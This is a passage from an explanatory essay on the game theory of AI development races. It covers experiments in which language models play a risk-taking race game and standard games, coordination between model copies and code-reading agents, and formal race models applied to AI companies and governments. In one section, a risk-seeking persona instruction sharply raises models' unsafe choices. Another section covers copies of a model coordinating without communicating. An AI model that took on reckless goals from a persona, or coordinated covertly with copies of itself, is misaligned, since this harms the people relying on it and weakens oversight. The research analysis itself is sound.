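*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under strong selection, the model predicts 99% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. These predictions are far from the participants' results, which were 64%, 56% and 56% respectively.

The best fit to the participants has a mutation rate of 5% and a selection strength β of only 0.01. With selection this weak, even a strategy that earns 50 points more, half the value of the prize, is copied only 62% of the time. A population choosing among the four strategies at random would play Unsafe half the time, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns each strategy into another of the four. The payoffs therefore have to account for only the remaining 6 to 14 percentage points. The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing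 how the participants behaved, so the fit is not an independent test.

The noise in the model might represent bounded rationality, meaning that people do not always best respond because their computation, information or attention is limited. Participants had to weigh a risk that built up over a race of unknown length, in an experiment that took about 20 minutes. But the noise could equally represent differences in what people wanted from the game, and the model's fit to the data does not distinguish between these explanations.

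### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both of the original experimenters, had seven language models each play the same game against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano's share was close to the human figure of 56%, but its play was less varied. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, human play appeared in all eleven groups, while most models' play fell mostly into a few.

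Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch that equilibrium analysis predicts. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also played Safe at 60%, where the four-strategy analysis predicts Unsafe. This pattern would match the better equilibrium of the two-strategy game at every risk level, since both players get a higher payoff from playing Safe together than from playing Unsafe together whenever the maximum risk is above about 13%.

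A model can make legal moves without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it identified the current state of the race in only 37% of cases, updated it correctly after a move in 22%, and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17%. An equilibrium prediction assumes that players know what game they are playing, and this model mostly did not. The result is weak evidence about larger models, which may track the race without difficulty.

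Qwen's choices also depended on wording that should not have mattered. It never chose Unsafe, at any risk level, when the prompt described a technology race, but chose it up to about a third of the time when the prompt told a different story with identical rules. In another test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Changing the story then altered the model's behaviour when P meant Safe, but not when Q did.

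Instructions about character had a much larger effect. Across the models tested this way, replacing the most cautious description of the company's executive with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models may still be acting rationally, because such an instruction can change a model's goals. But a forecaster who knows only how the game awards points is missing much of what determines an AI agent's behaviour.

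### Language models in standard games

In better-known games, language models often cooperate where equilibrium predicts they will not. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

Teo concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. These differences don't all point in the same direction, since cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma moves a player away from equilibrium. Exceptions include the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different outcomes, where models did worse than people. Many of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Teo could rarely get the size of the difference from the abstracts.

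According to Teo, people depart from the theoretical solution because they cannot do the full calculation, while models were trained on textbooks that contain the solution and can reproduce it. This explanation fits the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. The equilibrium is the lowest number allowed, and models choose closer to it than people do. People also choose lower numbers when they play against models. The explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma badly, because the textbook solution there is to defect.

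Cooperation over many rounds is harder to interpret, because it may itself be an equilibrium. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of a strategy that cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. When both players use it, neither gains by switching to another strategy, provided the game has no fixed end and both care enough about the future. The folk theorem shows that repeated games usually have a great many such equilibria.

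The resource game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* lasted ten rounds, so this defence of cooperation does not apply directly. Neither agent has a reason to cooperate in the last round, since no rounds follow it, and by the same logic neither has a reason to cooperate in any earlier round. In one example, two agents bid for a resource worth 2 points. Each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and keeps 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each keeps 0.9. The agents lowered their bids, but the prompt had told them that doing so together would benefit everyone, and had advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. When the prompt asked them to maximise their profit in the current round only, they reached the Nash equilibrium. The experiment shows that models can carry out a cooperative plan, but is weaker evidence that they would think of one.

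Kang proves that reasoning agents eventually come close to equilibrium in repeated play. These results do not necessarily contradict the theorem, because it sets no limit on how long this takes, and a race may be over in nine rounds. For the agents Kang considers, the proof also assumes that each one has a finite list of strategies its rival might be using, that the true strategy is on the list, and that experience eventually rules out the others that matter.

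Kang's experiments illustrate how little we can learn from the theorem about which equilibrium the agents will reach. Two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played five games for at least 200 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents scored 100% under every method of prompting on a test of whether late play was consistent with some equilibrium, but both mutual cooperation and mutual defection passed the test. Kang then named a particular cooperative plan in the prompt and told the agents to expect their rival to follow it. Agents that guessed the rival's strategy and simulated the consequences of their own followed the plan in 99.5% of late rounds, while agents that chose directly or predicted only the next move never followed it. When the agents that simulated consequences had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, their score fell to 73%.

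### Copies, and agents that can read each other's code

Two AI agents may be copies of the same model, which almost never happens with human players. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies can coordinate without communicating. They told each of thirteen models that its counterpart was the same model, then had the two play a single round. A score of 0 meant the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 meant the best possible joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all of them.

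Copies can get a positive score without doing better than any equilibrium. If both players gain by matching, for instance, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the copies have only managed to choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so a high score there departs from the standard prediction.

Copies have more trouble when they need to act differently, because identical reasoning tends to lead both to the same action. In games that reward different choices, several smaller open-weight models, whose parameters are public, scored below −0.5, which is close to the worst possible outcome. Results were also poor in teams of two or three agents with three actions each, where almost every model scored below 0 in most games. The team tests left out Gemini and GPT because of cost, so it is unclear whether stronger models would have done better.

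Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that such possibilities call for new work on the foundations of game theory. In the standard analysis of a prisoner's dilemma, each player should defect. But an agent facing its copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Whether the agent should therefore cooperate depends on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome the agent should expect if it takes that action, so it recommends cooperation. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects, and recommends defection because one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

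Agents that are not copies might still be able to read each other's code. Suppose two designers each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. If both programs cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves, neither designer gains by switching to a different program, because the other program would then defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this cooperation is fragile, since any difference in the code ends it.

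A more robust program cooperates outright with probability 1% and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the rest copy it, so both programs cooperate. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, each designer then gets 3, while a designer who switched to a program that always defects would average only 1.03. The pair of programs is still a Nash equilibrium, but of a game in which the designers choose programs instead of actions. An analyst who left the programs out would wrongly predict defection.

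Simulation can also change what an agent believes about its own situation. Suppose one agent can send another $10, which triples on the way, and the recipient can return part of it. A selfish recipient would normally return nothing, so a selfish sender would send nothing. But if the sender can simulate the recipient first, a recipient holding $30 may be in the simulation. In that case, returning money would persuade the sender to send the $10 in the real game. How much to return depends on how likely the recipient thinks it is to be in the simulation.

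Philosophers disagree about how the recipient should calculate that probability, and standard game theory has no agreed answer. If there is a 50% chance that the sender runs one simulation before the real game, some say an agent about to act should put the chance that there is no simulation at 1/2. Others say 1/3, because the agent decides twice if there is a simulation and only once if there isn't.

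These possibilities allow AI agents to cooperate where ordinary players would have no reason to trust each other, but they do not ensure that the agents will. Always defecting is still an equilibrium in the game between programs, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms have tended to reach mutual defection in both program games and repeated games.

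## What AI companies and governments have done

The race experiment had fixed rules and known payoffs. Theorists who study real companies and governments have to assume the rules and payoffs, then work out how much safety each competitor would give up for speed.

### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When *e* is 0,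 a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the team loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, the risk is 60%, and halving the enmity reduces it to 20%.

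More information can raise the risk. In the two-team example, the risk is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both teams know both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would not gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. This level is Δ/*e* for a lead of Δ, so the leader takes fewer precautions when the race is close. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no capabilities, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

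In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in their model watch each other and can change speed at any time, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once. The information also differs. In the 2013 model, knowing how capable a rival is may encourage a team to take risks, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival slow down may encourage a firm to slow down too.

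### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the industry's fixed resources, a larger share goes to speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

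In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm may as well join the AI race and hope to win, because a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it took part.

A much simpler game illustrates the point. Suppose racing has a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and a 70% chance of success worth 40 to the winner. A firm without rivals would expect 28 − 30 = −2 from racing, so it would not start. If a rival is certain to race, a firm that stays out expects −30. If it joins, it expects 14 − 30 = −16, assuming that the two firms are equally likely to win and that its entry does not change the risk, so it joins.

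Firms in this position may sincerely want rules that slow everyone down. Bueno de Mesquita says common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This would explain why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development.

### Companies

If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, we would expect them to break unenforced safety promises that slow them down. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly did not keep the promise. This fits the prediction, but OpenAI could also have lost confidence in the team's approach.

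Company leaders have since called for restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to make such an agreement enforceable (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

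These statements are weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. As in Aumann's argument about promises, a company gains from its rivals' restraint whatever it plans to do itself. The companies may also have commercial reasons for making them. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

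Actions are better evidence if the company gives something up by taking them. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) described a lull at the frontier and compared it to a caution flag in motor racing. The companies had no formal agreement to slow down, so the lull might have been tacit cooperation or just a gap between releases. Development inside the companies may not have slowed, since Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

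Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which no company should slow down alone. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining, the main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

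Two other race models are consistent with such a delay if Anthropic was ahead. In the 2013 model, the leader spends its lead on safety, and a lead of a few months could be long enough for a six-week delay. In one of the equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower races while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safe level and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up.

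The benefits of the delay may also have made up for the lost time. Better security protects a valuable asset from theft, and a reputation for caution helps with hiring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei describing how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but doubts the overall strategy, because Anthropic's own pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race too.

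Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). A racing company would raise money, but so would any fast-growing business. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. With few competitors, firms may spend part of the extra money on safety.

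### Governments

If states are in a prisoner's dilemma, each should speed up its own companies and try to slow its rival's. Much US policy fits this description. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan, whose title includes "Winning the Race". When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump complained of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself supports three bills, including one on chip security, as ways of restraining China.

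A government in a trust dilemma would act the same way if it expected China to race. It might also favour fast development whatever China does, because it wants economic growth.

Some official plans suggest restraint. By August 2026 the White House planned to vet the most capable models before their wide release. But vetting restricts release rather than development, so a government that wanted to win the race could still support vetting, for instance to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. A company could keep improving a model internally while it waited for approval. If rivals could not see that progress, the wait would prolong the secrecy that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

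In November, California proposed safety measures that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Race models usually treat a country as one player with one set of payoffs, but here a state and the federal government favored different policies. Companies are divided too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone.

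### Why conduct rarely refutes a model

An analyst can usually find payoffs that explain what a company did. In the example with a prize of 40 and a payoff of −100 for catastrophe, racing alone is the better choice if the chance of catastrophe is below about 29%. If the company races when its rival has held back, the analyst can conclude that it thinks the chance is lower than that, and if it holds back, that it thinks the chance is higher. Neither choice can contradict the model unless there is separate evidence of what the company believes.

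The company may also misjudge its situation, either by underestimating the danger or by wrongly expecting its rival to race. Its conduct would then be a poor guide to the true payoffs, even if it responded perfectly to the payoffs it believed it faced.

Repetition allows still more outcomes. The folk theorem covers games that the same players repeat without a fixed end. If the players care enough about the future, any average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of play can arise in a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

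In the developers' prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose both companies restrain themselves until one of them races, and then both race forever. A company that races first gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which requires δ to be at least 1/3. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium. Companies that are patient enough could also take turns racing alone, alternating between 5 and 0 and averaging about 2.5 each.

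A real AI race may not repeat in this way. One company might win a permanent advantage, or a catastrophe might end the race. The threat of future racing also does little to deter a company whose rival cannot see what it is doing.

Some models rule out certain outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh consider equilibria in which every threat would be worth carrying out. They find that two firms that start level at the edge of safety must race forever if the risk is low and they discount the future enough. When the risk is high, perpetual racing is impossible in equilibrium. If internal documents showed that companies believed the risk was high, and they raced anyway with full knowledge of each other's progress, that would be evidence against the model.

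### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In the game with a prize of 40, the answer can also depend on the risk. The table gives a firm's expected payoff at three levels of risk. If neither firm races, both get 0.

| Chance of catastrophe | Races alone | Both race | Holds back while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 8 | −10 |
| 20% | 12 | −4 | −20 |
| 30% | −2 | −16 | −30 |

At 10%, both firms are better off if both race than if neither does. At 20%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm gains by racing whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither raced. At 30%, it is a trust dilemma, because a firm no longer gains by racing alone.

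People who deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma argue that a catastrophe would do far more harm than winning would do good. If the harm is *k* times the benefit, a firm whose rival is holding back does better to hold back too once the probability of catastrophe from racing exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if the harm equals the benefit, 10% if it is nine times as large, and 1% if it is 99 times as large. The fear of losing does not change the threshold, because a firm cannot lose to a rival that is also holding back.

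Fear of a rival's success raises the confidence a firm needs before holding back. At a 30% risk, a firm should hold back only if it is more than 87.5% confident that its rival will too. If the rival's success would also reduce the loser's payoff by 40, the firm must be more than 93% confident. At a 50% risk with the original payoffs, 25% confidence is enough.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that higher stakes do not restrain firms once a race has begun. When the rival is certain to race, a firm that holds back still suffers any catastrophe, so the expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out, and only the prize affects the decision (see the last two columns of the table). Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms deploy AGI despite a negative expected value. A worse catastrophe widens this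 region because it makes more races unprofitable without stopping them. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

Tan's conclusion depends on taking the rival's racing as given. He contrasts his model with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and restraint becomes stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down at any time and the danger depends on the most advanced firm. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by pausing, and if the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

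The cancellation also requires that a second racer adds no danger. In the 30% example, if a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe above about 42%, a firm would do better to stay out even against a rival that was certain to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's payoff is 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. They object that racing increases several dangers, including war and misuse, and that safety tests are of little use to a country that cannot stop when a test fails. They therefore lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for both sides, but racing is still each side's best choice whatever the other does. For mutual restraint to be stable, the payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3.

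They also doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate the rest, since rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. They argue that a country's own choices affect whether its opponent races, so it should not assume that its opponent is certain to race.

### Changing the game

An equilibrium belongs to a particular game, and players can sometimes change the game. Analysts sometimes overlook this and treat a bad equilibrium as inevitable. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example of changing the game. If a surprise attack could destroy all of an enemy's weapons, each side might strike first for fear of being struck. Submarines and other forces that can survive an attack allow the victim to retaliate, which makes striking first worse than holding back.

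Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a country find a rival's submarines and missiles, or by attacking the rival's command systems before it can respond.

Competitors in an AI race could change the payoffs by sharing the prize. In the example with a 20% risk, if the winner had to give its rival 40% of the prize, a lone racer would expect a payoff of 0.8 × 24 − 20 = −0.8 instead of 12, so mutual restraint would become an equilibrium. Tan proposes combining prize-sharing with legal liability for unsafe deployment. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors slow down too, and that a cautious public AI project can have a similar effect.

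These remedies work only if the other side can rely on them. A country can build submarines without its enemy's consent, but a promise to slow down or share profits is worth little if nobody can check or enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such threats would not need the rival's consent, but they would require good information about its progress and could lead to war.

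According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), Amodei's September proposals begin with companies admitting outside evaluators for verification. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states as far as possible.

Faster detection does not always help. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm would like its rival to stop first. If trust is moderate, better monitoring can initially make restraint harder, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately is an equilibrium again. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

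Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. China's response would be evidence about whether its racing depends on what the United States does.
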